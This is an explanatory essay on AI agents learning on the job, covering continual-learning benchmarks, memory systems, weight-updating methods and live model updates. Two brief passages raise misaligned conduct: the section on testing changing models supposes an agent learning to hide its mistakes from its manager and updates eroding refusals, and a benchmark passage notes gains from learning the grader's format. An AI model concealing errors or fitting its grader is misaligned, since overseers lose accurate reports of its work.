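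Agents could also read too much into recent results. In the sales task, one agent scored 0.945, decided that it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames in New York, and forecast steady sales of about 228 a year for the next five years. When its score slipped to 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast sales rising from 321 to 580. The underlying growth rates in this task never change, but the agent let its latest score outweigh years of evidence about them.

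### Plain context and memory systems

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms systems built to manage memory, but their results were mixed. With Sonnet 4.6, plain context beat the notepad by 25.4 to 18.2 percent. With GPT-5.4, it easily beat ACE at less than a third of the cost, but its gain of 20.1 percent was about the same as the 20.2 percent gain from Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the relevant ones. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad was slightly ahead of plain context, by 9.4 to 6.2 percent, though the margins of error overlap.

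The evidence that plain context is ahead is stronger on total score, where it led Mem0 by 20.1 to 15.1 percent on a scale that uses the same baseline for every system. The margins of error are 9.1 and 6.4 points, so even this lead may be due to chance. Mem0 had a lower total score but gained as much, because its wiped scores were lower on five of the six tasks. The leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain with Snorkel AI has different figures from the paper and shows Mem0 ahead on gain by 22.4 to 18.9 percent.

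The two methods reached the same average by doing well on different tasks. Plain context was much better at the radio task, which requires a complete list of up to 13 channels. Mem0 was set to retrieve only the ten most relevant memories at each step, which may have been too few. Mem0 gained more on the database and code tasks, where an agent usually needs one or two facts at a time. For a firm choosing between them, the kind of work is a better guide than the average.

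Some of the lower rankings are fragile. GPT-5.4 with a notepad gained 7.8 percent on average, the second-lowest figure of the twelve, but the average would have been 19 percent without the survival task. On that task, keeping its memory lowered its score by 48 percent of its headroom, mainly because its single run with memory wiped happened to score very well. The same model's wiped scores on the task ranged from 0.38 to 1.38 depending on the harness, and a perfect forecaster would score only 3.24. The leaderboard lists this system's average gain as 15.6 percent, twice the figure in the paper.

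ACE's poor result is harder to explain, because ACE greatly helped a different model on AppWorld in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. ACE had the highest score of any system on the code task, where an agent can run tests and see the results, much as it can in AppWorld. Its playbook helped little on the other tasks. ACE may work well for learning procedures with visible results but poorly for remembering particulars, although one benchmark is not enough to establish that.

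The methods also differed in how well they coped with change. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad retained the most useful knowledge when a task changed, but was slower to adapt afterwards. GPT-5.4 with plain context had almost no advantage on the first task after a change, and gained only after seeing some feedback on the new conditions. These differences are only suggestive, because the measure of stability is based on very few tasks.

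*ContinualSkillBench* found that, on average, a library of skills helped two models no more than keeping their earlier context did. The benchmark gives agents 100 tasks in each of five fields, with feedback after every task, and lets them write and revise the library. In law, finance and healthcare, the researchers also tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 with the context and feedback kept but no library. The average score was 0.47 when the agents did every task independently, 0.57 with the library and 0.57 with context alone. The library helped more on tasks that called for a repeatable procedure or a rigid output format, and context alone was often better on open-ended questions.

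*AGENTCL* also found that more elaborate memory did not reliably solve the problem. Shu and colleagues built a method that stores past interactions, insights and skills after filtering out unreliable experiences. They tested memory designs on coding, research and language tasks. Memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse, both on ordinary sequences of tasks and on tasks held back from the sequence.

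All these sequences are short, which favors simply keeping everything in context. The invoice agent would soon fill its context window and could no longer do that. Memory systems are meant for that situation, but these results provide little evidence of how well they would handle it. Claude Code, which compacts its context, came within two points of the winner, so an agent can summarize some of its context and still get a good result.

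### Faster work and better work

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, experience sped agents up more reliably than it improved their results. Five agents worked through series of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind a set of measurements, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its session and files throughout the series, and the other started afresh on each problem. The table gives scores out of 100, and the lead is the difference between the scores of the best solutions the two copies had found by that point.

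| Agent | Final score without a past | Average lead over the whole period | Lead after a quarter of the time | Lead at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | 21.3 | 44.6 | 1.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | 20.9 | 26.7 | 6.9 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | 7.5 | 18.3 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | 6.1 | 11.4 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | 3.0 | 18.9 | −0.5 |

Early on, all five agents did better when they kept their past experience than copies that started without it. Their average lead fell from 24.0 points after a quarter of the allotted time to 1.2 points at the deadline, when three of the five were slightly behind their fresh copies.

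The early leads look large partly because an agent scores zero until it submits a working solution. A fresh copy of Kimi K3 took nearly 19 minutes on average to do that, while the copy that kept its history took less than 10. Some of the time saved probably came from knowing how to submit an acceptable solution. Sonnet 4.6 made 71 failed submissions when it started fresh each time and 15 when it kept its history. Learning how to submit is useful, and new employees learn similar things in their first week, but it doesn't improve forecasting ability.

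Sonnet 4.6 was also the only agent whose final solutions improved substantially, by 7.6 points. Most of that gain came from two of the nine families of problems, finding equations (41 points) and forecasting energy use (18.5 points). The other seven improved by about one point on average.

The researchers ran most comparisons only once. They repeated the whole set three times for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the average lead varied by up to 7.1 points, which they call small compared with the overall effects. That variation is small next to the leads of Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6, but it is almost as large as Opus 5's lead and larger than the leads of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4. The evidence that keeping past experience speeds up every agent is therefore weaker than the evidence that it speeds up Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 a lot.

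The experiment with cards, which covered only the energy problems, had mixed results. Three agents' first solutions scored 2.6 to 5.9 points higher with cards from related problems than with cards from an unrelated series, but these agents were slower to find good solutions over the whole period. With related cards, Sonnet 4.6 had a worse first solution but found good solutions much faster. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, related and unrelated cards improved the final score over no cards by similar amounts, so the specific lessons added little to the final score. In one case, very specific cards led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of model than it might otherwise have chosen.

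These results seem to conflict with *Continual Learning Bench*, where agents that kept their earlier experience often finished with much better scores. The likely reason is that the wiped agents there couldn't freely recover what they had lost. The sales agent had no way to get back the years of data that the retailer had deleted, and every query counted against the database agent. In the machine-learning problems, by contrast, a fresh agent could usually rediscover what it needed within half an hour. On one series of these problems, the experienced agents' advantage in the final result shrank as the researchers raised the time limit from 15 minutes to an hour.

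Office work includes both situations. An invoice agent starting without memory could still work out Harlow's billing habits by studying the ledger for longer, so memory would only save it time. But it couldn't find the manager's correction by searching if the correction was never recorded outside that memory.

Some of the gains in *ContinualSkillBench* may have come from learning how answers were graded. Doing the tasks in sequence improved the average score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, counting only tasks with valid output in both runs, and in 13 of 15 when all tasks counted. The largest gains were in healthcare, where GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32 to 86 percent on questions that require an exact match with the reference answer. The model is unlikely to have learned that much medicine from a few dozen questions. Exact matching gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong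 form, so the feedback probably taught the model the form of answer the grader accepted. Learning how a manager likes reports written is likewise part of learning a job, but a few lines of instructions might have achieved the same gains.

### A high score without a comparison

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to ordinary professional work, with assignments from 89 occupations and nearly 24,000 input files. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the 600 levels and all five levels in 23.3 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, both run in Codex, each passed 33.2 percent of levels. The researchers present these figures as evidence that continual learning is a key challenge for current agents.

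The figures don't isolate learning, because no agent did the same levels with its memory wiped. Since a failure locks the later levels, the percentage would also be low for an agent that never needed to learn anything. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of passing every level it reaches. The share of all levels that it passes is

(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5

and it completes a whole task with probability p⁵. With p = 0.76, it passes 47 percent of all levels and completes 25 percent of the tasks, which is very close to the result for Opus 5. An agent that learned nothing and passed three quarters of the levels it attempted could therefore have produced this score. So could an agent that learned enough to keep pace with the rising difficulty.

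The effect of feedback is more informative. With feedback and a second submission, agents passed more levels, but the median improvement across 17 systems was only 5.3 percentage points. Suppose an agent passes a quarter of all levels with one submission, which requires a p of about 0.57. If its second submission had the same chance of success as its first, regardless of the feedback, p would rise to 0.82 and the agent would pass 56 percent of all levels, an improvement of 31 points. Since the actual improvement was far smaller, most failures must have been on levels that the agent was unlikely to pass on a second attempt, even with a diagnosis of the problem. This fits Sutskever's complaint about models that keep failing at something after being given the correction.

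### Do stronger models learn more?

If stronger models gain more from experience, better models might resolve the objection without any new method of learning. But if stronger models perform better from the start and gain no more from experience, the objection still holds, though agents may become good enough for the work anyway.

In *Continual Learning Bench*, the larger models learned less. Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 percent of its headroom and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4 percent, a difference that could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2 percent and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4 percent, a gap that is harder to dismiss as chance. The larger models did not start with higher scores either. With its memory wiped, Opus 4.7 scored below Sonnet 4.6 on four of the six tasks. Model size and general reputation are evidently poor guides to performance on these tasks, at least with the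 default settings that Asawa and colleagues used.

On the machine-learning problems, the stronger models' advantage seems to come more from starting higher. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best final scores without past experience, around 80, and past experience did not raise their scores. Sonnet 4.6 scored 70 without past experience and nearly caught up with them when it had some. A strong model may already know most of what a weaker one has to learn. That would also explain why the experienced workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study gained so little from the AI assistant.

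The ability to learn from experience may well have improved between 2024 and 2026, even if it doesn't follow the ranking of models within a single year. *ContinualSkillBench* includes a much older model, GPT-4o, whose average score rose from 0.25 to 0.33, or 10 percent of its headroom. Opus 4.7 gained 14 percent of its headroom and GPT-5.3-Codex 22 percent. GPT-4o wrote more skills than the stronger models and reused them less often, so it seems to have had trouble telling a general procedure from the details of one task. Rising scores on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest improvement, though only in learning within one short game.

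The most favorable reports concern Anthropic's Claude Fable models. Anthropic says that Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its outputs using its own notes. It also announced that the same memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8, according to a personal blog post, monkfrom.earth's *Claude Fable 5*. This is a secondhand report of a developer's claim about its own product, and three times a small gain could still be small. Epoch AI provides some independent support. In its test, agents play a game ten times and can carry specific information past a compaction only in their notes. The Fable models were the only ones that benefited significantly from a longer context before compaction. That may mean they make better use of a long history, but it doesn't measure how much they improved from the first game to the tenth.

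No Fable model has a score on *Continual Learning Bench*. In late November 2026, its leaderboard still listed the original twelve systems, the newest based on Opus 4.7. Other leaderboards on Snorkel AI's site already had entries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Snorkel AI is working on human scores for some of the benchmark's tasks.

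## Why are the weights not updated during deployment?

All twelve systems on that leaderboard had frozen weights, so anything they gained from earlier tasks reached them through the context window. An alternative is to keep training the model on each day's work, using the same small steps that produced its weights. The computation would be affordable, since a day's invoices contain little text. But new training tends to damage what the model has already learned, and one day at one firm provides very little training data.

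### One weight and two kinds of invoice

Suppose a toy model has a single weight, w, and uses it to decide how many months to move an invoice from its printed date. Freight bills come a month late, so they need w = −1. Insurance bills come a month early, so they need w = +1. The error on each kind is the squared distance from the right value:

freight error = (w + 1)²

insurance error = (w − 1)²

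Training on freight brings w to −1. The firm then trains the model only on insurance bills, with a step size η of 0.25. The gradient of the insurance error is 2(w − 1), so each step moves w half the remaining distance to +1.

| Steps of training on insurance | w | Insurance error | Freight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 3.06 |

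After three training steps, the model is nearly right about insurance but books freight 1.75 months too late. This is catastrophic forgetting, and it happened because the training data included no freight bills to limit the change in w.

Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones. With equal numbers of each, w settles at 0 and both errors are 1, which halves the total error but still leaves the model wrong on both kinds of bill. Regularisation adds a penalty for moving a weight away from its old value, so training minimises (w − 1)² + λ(w + 1)². With λ = 3, w stops at −0.5, where the freight error is 0.25 but the insurance error is 2.25. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known version, sets larger penalties on the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. Developers can also add parameters. If they freeze w at −1 and add a second weight, v = 2, used only for insurance, the model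 moves insurance bills by w + v = 1 month and both errors are zero, provided the model can tell which kind of bill it has.

The toy case exaggerates the conflict, because a network with billions of weights usually has settings that suit both tasks. Replay helps training find them, so it works better in practice than in the toy case. But Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, point out that the amount a model has to replay grows with its experience, and that modern models go through many rounds of training, all of whose results need to be preserved. LoRA, a popular method that adds a small set of trainable weights and freezes the original ones, forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less.

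### What a single correction can teach

The manager's sentence about Harlow is a single training example. A program could train the model on it a hundred times, but the model might learn little beyond the wording, and training on such narrow data strongly alters weights that serve other purposes. For this reason, Lin and colleagues describe learning a preference from one user message as especially difficult. In their experiments, they paraphrased each new fact until they had enough versions to fill a batch of 64.

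Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to produce its own study material. Their method, SEAL, has the following steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of things the passage implies.
2. A program trains a small set of extra weights on the list.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
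4. The program picks out the self-edits that led to better answers, and trains the model to write more like them.

A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly before any update. Training it on the passage alone raised accuracy to only 33.5 percent, while training it on the passage and its own list of implications raised accuracy to 39.7 percent. After two rounds of training at writing such lists, the model reached 47.0 percent, slightly better than with lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1. Training on a passage alone therefore adds very little knowledge to the weights, and most of the improvement comes from how the passage is restated.

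In 2025, Patel considered having a model turn a manager's remark into practice problems for itself, but thought it would be really hard. SEAL does something similar, and its results show some of the difficulty. Scoring one self-edit requires training and testing a separate version of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of practice used 50 passages with five self-edits each, which would take two to three hours if they were scored one at a time. Every passage also came with questions and correct answers, which managers do not usually supply. And when the model learned passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell.

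A second experiment used a model with 1 billion weights on grid puzzles, where the self-edit set how to vary the examples and how long to train. Practice raised the success rate from 20 to 72.5 percent, but the test had only eight puzzles, all selected by the researchers from those they knew the model could solve after suitable training.

Vague feedback is another obstacle, because training needs a target answer or a score, and a comment like "this doesn't feel right" provides neither. Silence is worse, because a program that counted it as approval would train any mistakes the manager missed into the weights, where nobody could find them by reading.

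### Using the context as a teacher

Self-distillation tries to move what a model learns in context into its weights. In the version by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, one model plays two roles. The teacher sees a task x together with an expert's worked example c, while the student sees only the task. The student writes an answer, and training adjusts its weights so that, at each token, its probabilities come closer to those the teacher would have given. The quantity to reduce is

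L(θ) = D(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c))

where π_θ(· | x) is the student's distribution over answers, π(· | x, c) is the teacher's, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. (In practice the researchers got better results by measuring the divergence in the opposite direction.) Afterwards, the model should behave as though it had seen the example.

Self-distillation causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because it requires smaller changes. The student trains on answers it wrote itself, and the teacher is the same model given some extra text. On a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, the teacher's behavior differed from the original model's about half as much as the behavior of a model fine-tuned on experts' answers did. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught one model chemistry questions, tool use and clinical reasoning in turn.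 It kept each skill while learning the next, whereas a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning lost each skill soon after moving on.

They also taught a model about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. It then answered 89 percent of questions about them fully correctly, compared with 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9 percent after further training on the plain text. The original model scored 91 percent when given the right article for each question. Updating the weights therefore worked about as well as a retrieval system that always finds the right article. Real retrieval systems sometimes fail to do so, and knowledge in the weights takes up no room in the context window, so the result is still useful.

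But the student can't learn much that the teacher doesn't know, and the teacher's only advantage is what it can get from its context. The method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, whose in-context learning was weak, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion, the largest size tried. A frontier model would presumably make an even better teacher. Self-distillation could probably turn the note about Harlow into a lasting habit, but it would not teach a model to pick Patel's clips if examples in the context window can't. This kind of weight update eases the limit on space without fixing poor learning from examples, which Sutskever thinks is the more basic weakness.

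The method takes about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, and the model still loses some earlier ability. It can also teach bad habits, as when some student models began their answers with "Based on the text..." though they had been given no text. The biggest gap for office use is that Shenfeld and colleagues relied on expert examples and left noisy examples and user conversations to later work. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method whose teacher is given feedback such as error messages instead of an example answer. That would suit a programmer's agent better than a bookkeeper's, since most mistakes in a ledger produce no error message.

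### Changing only some of the weights

Lin and colleagues attack forgetting by limiting which weights a new fact can touch. In a model of 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one of the feedforward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of a model's knowledge, with a memory of a million slots. Each token reads only 128 of them. For every new batch of text, the training program scores each slot i:

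score(i) = (share of this batch's lookups that went to slot i) × log((N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1))

A slot's score is its share of the lookups multiplied by log((N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1)), where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that receives 4 percent of the lookups and is used in 9 of the ordinary batches scores 0.04 × log(1001/10), or 0.18. Another slot receives 8 percent but is used in 999 ordinary batches, perhaps because it helps with grammar, and scores less than 0.0001. The program changes the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

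The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts in sequence, then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score on these questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 71 percent with LoRA and 89 percent with full fine-tuning, neither of which taught it the new facts any better. Choosing the slots well was essential, because training every slot that a batch used still caused serious forgetting.

Most existing models have no such memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to already trained models and likewise reports fast learning with little forgetting, whereas with full fine-tuning the models learned little and became much worse at mathematics problems. Both papers test whether a model can recall facts. A fact about Harlow would fit in a few slots, but it is less clear that a skill would, since it may depend on weights that many other skills share.

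A developer can vary how often weights change instead of choosing which ones change. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Nested Learning* that the attention calculation in a transformer adapts to every new token, while the feedforward layers never adapt once training ends. Their design, Hope, puts a series of feedforward blocks between these extremes, with some updating every few hundred tokens and others much less often. The fast blocks pick up new material quickly but soon lose it. Because the slow blocks change little and keep what they learn for longer, the model can partly recover what a fast block has forgotten.

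The researchers converted Llama models of 3 and 8 billion weights to this design with some further training. In one test, a model had to learn to translate two little-known languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model relying on its context lost most of what it had gained. The version with three extra levels of memory nearly matched what the ordinary model had achieved when it learned each language separately. Translation is closer to what an office needs than recalling facts is, because the model must apply what it has learned to new sentences.

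Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, train a model on a text as it reads. The model's attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes one training step on predicting them, which changes the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second, frozen feedforward layer that protects what the model knew before. During the original training, the researchers simulated this process many times and adjusted the starting weights so that the errors would be low after the updates.

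With 3 billion weights and a text of 128,000 tokens, this model predicted the next token slightly better than one with full attention and processed the text 2.7 times as fast. But it found a pass key hidden in the text only 6 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for full attention. Compressing a text into weights preserves its general meaning but loses exact details, which an accounts department needs. Tandon and colleagues expect the two kinds of memory to complement each other. Their method also starts every text from the same weights, so the model would retain what it learned from one text to the next only if developers chose not to reset them. Initial training at the usual text length was 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary transformer, a serious drawback for a company that spends months training a model.

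The experiments that introduced these five methods used models with at most 14 billion weights, and none tested an agent over weeks of work. The task most like office work was choosing a single tool.

### MetaClaw's simulated workdays

*MetaClaw*, from March 2026, combines written rules with weight updates in an agent that edits files and runs commands. When the agent fails, a language model reads the record and writes a rule, such as "always make a backup before changing a file", which the harness can add to the context immediately. The system also collects records of later work, which a second model scores. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. Training runs only when the system infers that the user is away, based on the hours set for sleep, half an hour without typing, or a meeting in the user's calendar.

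The training program discards records that predate the latest rule. Otherwise, it might penalize the weights for a missing backup, a problem the new rule has already solved.

The test had two parts, the first lasting 30 simulated days and the second 14. The researchers ran the full system only on Kimi-K2.5, and also tried the rules alone on GPT-5.2. "Files correct" is the percentage of file tasks on which the agent's output passed every check.

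| Model and method | Accuracy, first part | Files correct, first part | Accuracy, second part | Files correct, second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, unchanged | 21.4 | 2.0 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5, rules | 28.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 33.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5, rules and weight updates | 40.6 | 16.5 | 39.6 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.2, unchanged | 41.1 | 14.7 | 44.9 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.2, rules | 44.0 | 17.1 | 49.1 | 67.5 |

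For Kimi-K2.5, the rules alone produced about a third of the full improvement in accuracy. This is some of the best evidence for the objection's third premise, that notes cannot carry everything a worker learns. In one task, the agent had to add a record with four fields to a log. With the rules alone, it formatted the time correctly but left out the list of changes. After the weight updates, it followed the rules more reliably and filled in all four fields.

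In the first part, the advantage was greatest around days 19 and 20, but from day 23 onwards all five versions of the agent fell to similarly low scores. The tasks get harder each day, so the agent may have kept learning but still faced tasks it couldn't do. In the second part, where more of the file tasks depend on following fixed rules, the fully adapted agent got about 9 percent of files correct in the first four days and 100 percent on days 12 and 14.

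No run used weight updates without the rules, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed to the full system. Training improved the work on files but slightly lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions, a mild case of the same conflict as with freight and insurance. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves and warn that gains of this size may not carry over to real work. GPT-5.2 with no adaptation did about as well as the fully adapted Kimi-K2.5, so a firm with this workload could have bought the better model instead of doing the training.

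### Updates from live products

At least one company does update a model's weights from live use. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next change. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers give a clear training signal when they accept or reject its suggestions. Cursor trains the model on these decisions and releases new versions throughout the day, an approach it calls unusual.

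Cursor announced that one new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, programmers who worked as before would have accepted almost exactly as many suggestions in total. Most of the improvement therefore came from withholding unwelcome suggestions. This is useful, and Patel's editors learned the same sort of thing, but it doesn't mean the model could suggest more of what programmers needed.

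Cursor has extended the method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result before release. So the objection's first premise, that a deployed model's weights are frozen, is no longer true of every product, though each version stays fixed until the next replaces it.

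But all of Cursor's users get the same new weights. Tandon and colleagues contrast a chatbot that its developer updates every hour, which is identical for every user at any moment, with a person, whose brain learns from one life. Composer may become better at programming in general from one afternoon to the next, but training on billions of tokens from everyone's projects will teach it very little about why one firm's code contains a strange line. Claude Code and Codex store that kind of local knowledge in external memory.

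### One model for each customer

An agent that learned one workplace by updating its weights would need its own copy of the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so full copies for a thousand firms would need a thousand terabytes of storage. Running the copies would cost more than storing them. A provider saves money by loading one set of weights into its processors and using it to process many customers' requests together, which it can't do if every customer has a different model.

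Adapters avoid most of this problem. An adapter with a thousandth as many weights as the model would take up a gigabyte, and the provider could still share the model's own weights across customers. But an adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so the firm would have to keep its records and train a new adapter for every new model, whereas it could keep using written notes.

Training one shared model on every firm's work is cheaper but creates a privacy problem. If the agent at Harlow's customer learned Harlow's prices through shared weights, the model might reveal them to one of Harlow's competitors. Training on acceptances and rejections exposes less than training on documents, but the rewarded responses may still contain a firm's names and figures. If a firm later asked for its data to be removed, this would be hard to do because no particular weight holds the data. Training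 a separate adapter for each firm would keep the firms' data separate, but they would no longer benefit from what the model could learn from the others.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it refuses dangerous requests, how well it could assist an attacker and whether it tries to deceive its users. The results apply to the weights they tested and may not hold after an update. A model's refusals are also learned and stored in its weights, so an update meant to teach bookkeeping could weaken them, just as training on insurance damaged performance on freight. Some users would try to cause such damage on purpose. An agent trained on its manager's reactions might also learn not to mention its mistakes, because it gets fewer complaints that way.

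Cursor's procedure partly addresses this concern, since every new version has to pass the company's tests before users get it. Those tests check for significant regressions, and a coding benchmark can detect a model that has become worse at coding. But testing for rare and dangerous behavior takes longer than five hours and often requires people. The problem would be much larger with separate weights. If a thousand firms each updated an adapter every night, their provider would have 365,000 models a year to check.

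Developers could run a short set of tests after each update and the full set every few weeks, and keep the last fully tested version as a backup. Limiting updates to an adapter or a few memory slots would make them easy to undo, though a small change in weights can still produce a large change in behavior. A note in external memory can also lead an agent to do something its developer never tested, but a manager can read the note.

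### Is deployment experience wasted?

Patel thinks experience from deployment is the most valuable data an AI company could have, and that companies are wasting it. Millions of copies of a model deal with real customers, unfamiliar software and the consequences of their own mistakes. Developers can't reproduce all of this in training, yet the copies don't pool what they learn from it.

The reply is that developers already recover some of this experience when they train the next version. Cursor does so several times a day, and other developers can use the conversations and ratings their customers let them keep. On this view, models do learn on the job, but slowly and all together, and their learning differs from human learning mainly in its delay.

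Training across many firms could teach a model some of what an agent needs, such as that hauliers often bill late and that it should check the delivery date before booking an invoice. The agent needed this habit for its forty-first supplier. But Harlow's new electronic slips concern only one customer, who may not let the developer see its records, and they would add little to a training run anyway. With a line in a text file, the agent can handle them by the next morning.

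Pooled training and local notes could together cover much of what a clerk learns in six months. They would still miss skills that matter in only one workplace and that nobody there can put into words, such as the video editor's sense of her audience. Her few hundred videos would also give any of the weight-updating methods little to train on.

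## Can agents do autonomous work without learning on the job?

The objection's fifth premise is that an autonomous employee must improve on the job. This is false for any job that an agent can do well enough on its first day, including jobs that a firm has rearranged to make that possible. For example, if Harlow printed the delivery date on its invoices, the firm would no longer need anyone who remembered that Harlow bills late.

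### Fitting the job to the agent

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models would transform the economy even if they stayed at about their mid-2025 level and never learned continually. He wrote that firms would "build around what the models can do" instead of giving up when a model didn't fit a job designed for a person. He also pointed out how little anyone had invested in fitting models to particular jobs. Some employers hire people for what they will be able to do in their fourth year, but few put comparable effort into an AI tool that a better model may soon replace. That effort would become worthwhile if progress stalled.

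An agent doesn't have to handle every case, either. Employees take unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, and Mowshowitz suggests that an agent could do the same with the help of a classifier, a program that recognizes such cases. Suppose the invoice agent refers 5 percent of its 140 daily invoices, or seven, to the manager, who spends three minutes on each. A new clerk might start with as many questions but have only one or two a day by the sixth month, while an agent that retained nothing from earlier cases would still have seven. The manager would spend 21 minutes a day answering them, which is tiresome but much cheaper than employing a clerk.

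Referral works only if the agent can tell that a case is unusual. A Harlow invoice looks ordinary, so nothing about it would prompt the agent or the classifier to flag it. Somebody has to find out about Harlow and change the form, the standing instructions or the software check. People in the rebuilt office keep learning and put what they learn into the process, while the agent stays the same. This is enough to support Mowshowitz's claim about the economy, but the firm still depends on someone noticing such problems.

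Every, a media company that has rebuilt itself around coding agents, reports more work for people. Its staff use the agents all day, and its workforce has grown from four to around 30 since the days of GPT-3. This is only an anecdote, and a successful young company would probably have hired people anyway.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, agreed that learning on the job is very useful and that mass automation of office work would take further progress in AI. But he thought that agents were limited at most useful tasks by something other than their inability to learn on the job. In mid-2025 they could not match a person given three hours for a software engineering task, and he thought this was because they were bad at acting as agents, or simply confused.

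### Collecting data on every task

In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's Trenton Bricken said that office tasks would be automated even if AI progress stalled. He argued that automating them would be worthwhile "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". His colleague Sholto Douglas, interviewed with him, added that existing algorithms were sufficient, given enough of the right data, and that the cost was trivial compared with the salaries involved.

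Douglas imagined training a model on recordings of "every screen in America", then using reinforcement learning on tasks whose results are easy to judge, such as whether a website works and people like it. Patel asked whether progress would slow as tasks got longer and the model had to wait longer for each result. Bricken answered that once a model had mastered the basics, it could practice the hard parts separately, as people do. Douglas conceded that some feedback can't be hurried, because the cells in a biology experiment, for example, need time to grow.

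The economics depend heavily on how many people do the same task. Collecting data on it pays if

N × s × w × T > C

where N is the number of people who do the task, s the share of their time it takes, w their yearly pay, T the number of years the data stay useful and C the cost of collecting the data and training on them. Suppose 100,000 bookkeepers earning $50,000 each spend a tenth of their time matching freight bills to delivery slips. The task costs employers $500 million a year, so an AI company could spend lavishly on it. Patel's biologist, who decides which dots on a slide are macrophages, might spend a twentieth of a $100,000 salary on that. If her laboratory changes how it prepares slides after a year, anyone who spends more than $5,000 on the data loses money.

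Bricken and Douglas are probably right about the first kind of task and Patel about the second. They disagree about how much of the world's pay goes to each, which nobody seems to have measured. Patel says that even one person's tasks differ from day to day, so a fixed set of skills can't automate a single job. The startup Mechanize is betting that he is wrong, and builds simulated workplaces in which agents can practise. It estimates that American workers are paid around $18 trillion a year, according to Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*. Douglas and Patel have both invested in Mechanize, so Patel evidently thinks its approach has some commercial value even if it doesn't produce the equivalent of an employee.

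### Task length

METR estimates how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later METR correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how far past that point the best models have gone.

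The horizon therefore rose about sixteenfold in little more than a year, although none of these models updated its weights during use. Anyone who expected agents to stall at tasks of an hour or two until they could learn on the job was wrong. Patel thought an agent would manage a week of tax preparation before it learned as people do, so he had not expected that stall.

Sixteen hours of work may also take much less time for someone who already knows the code. In METR's comparison on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. If those ratios held generally, a maintainer could do 16 hours of a newcomer's work in between one and three hours. The comparison was tiny, but maintainers are surely faster than newcomers.

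If a model fails half the time, someone also has to check which tasks it got wrong. The measurement treats each task separately, so a long time horizon can't show whether an agent would do its fortieth task in the same office better than its first.

### Bun in eleven days

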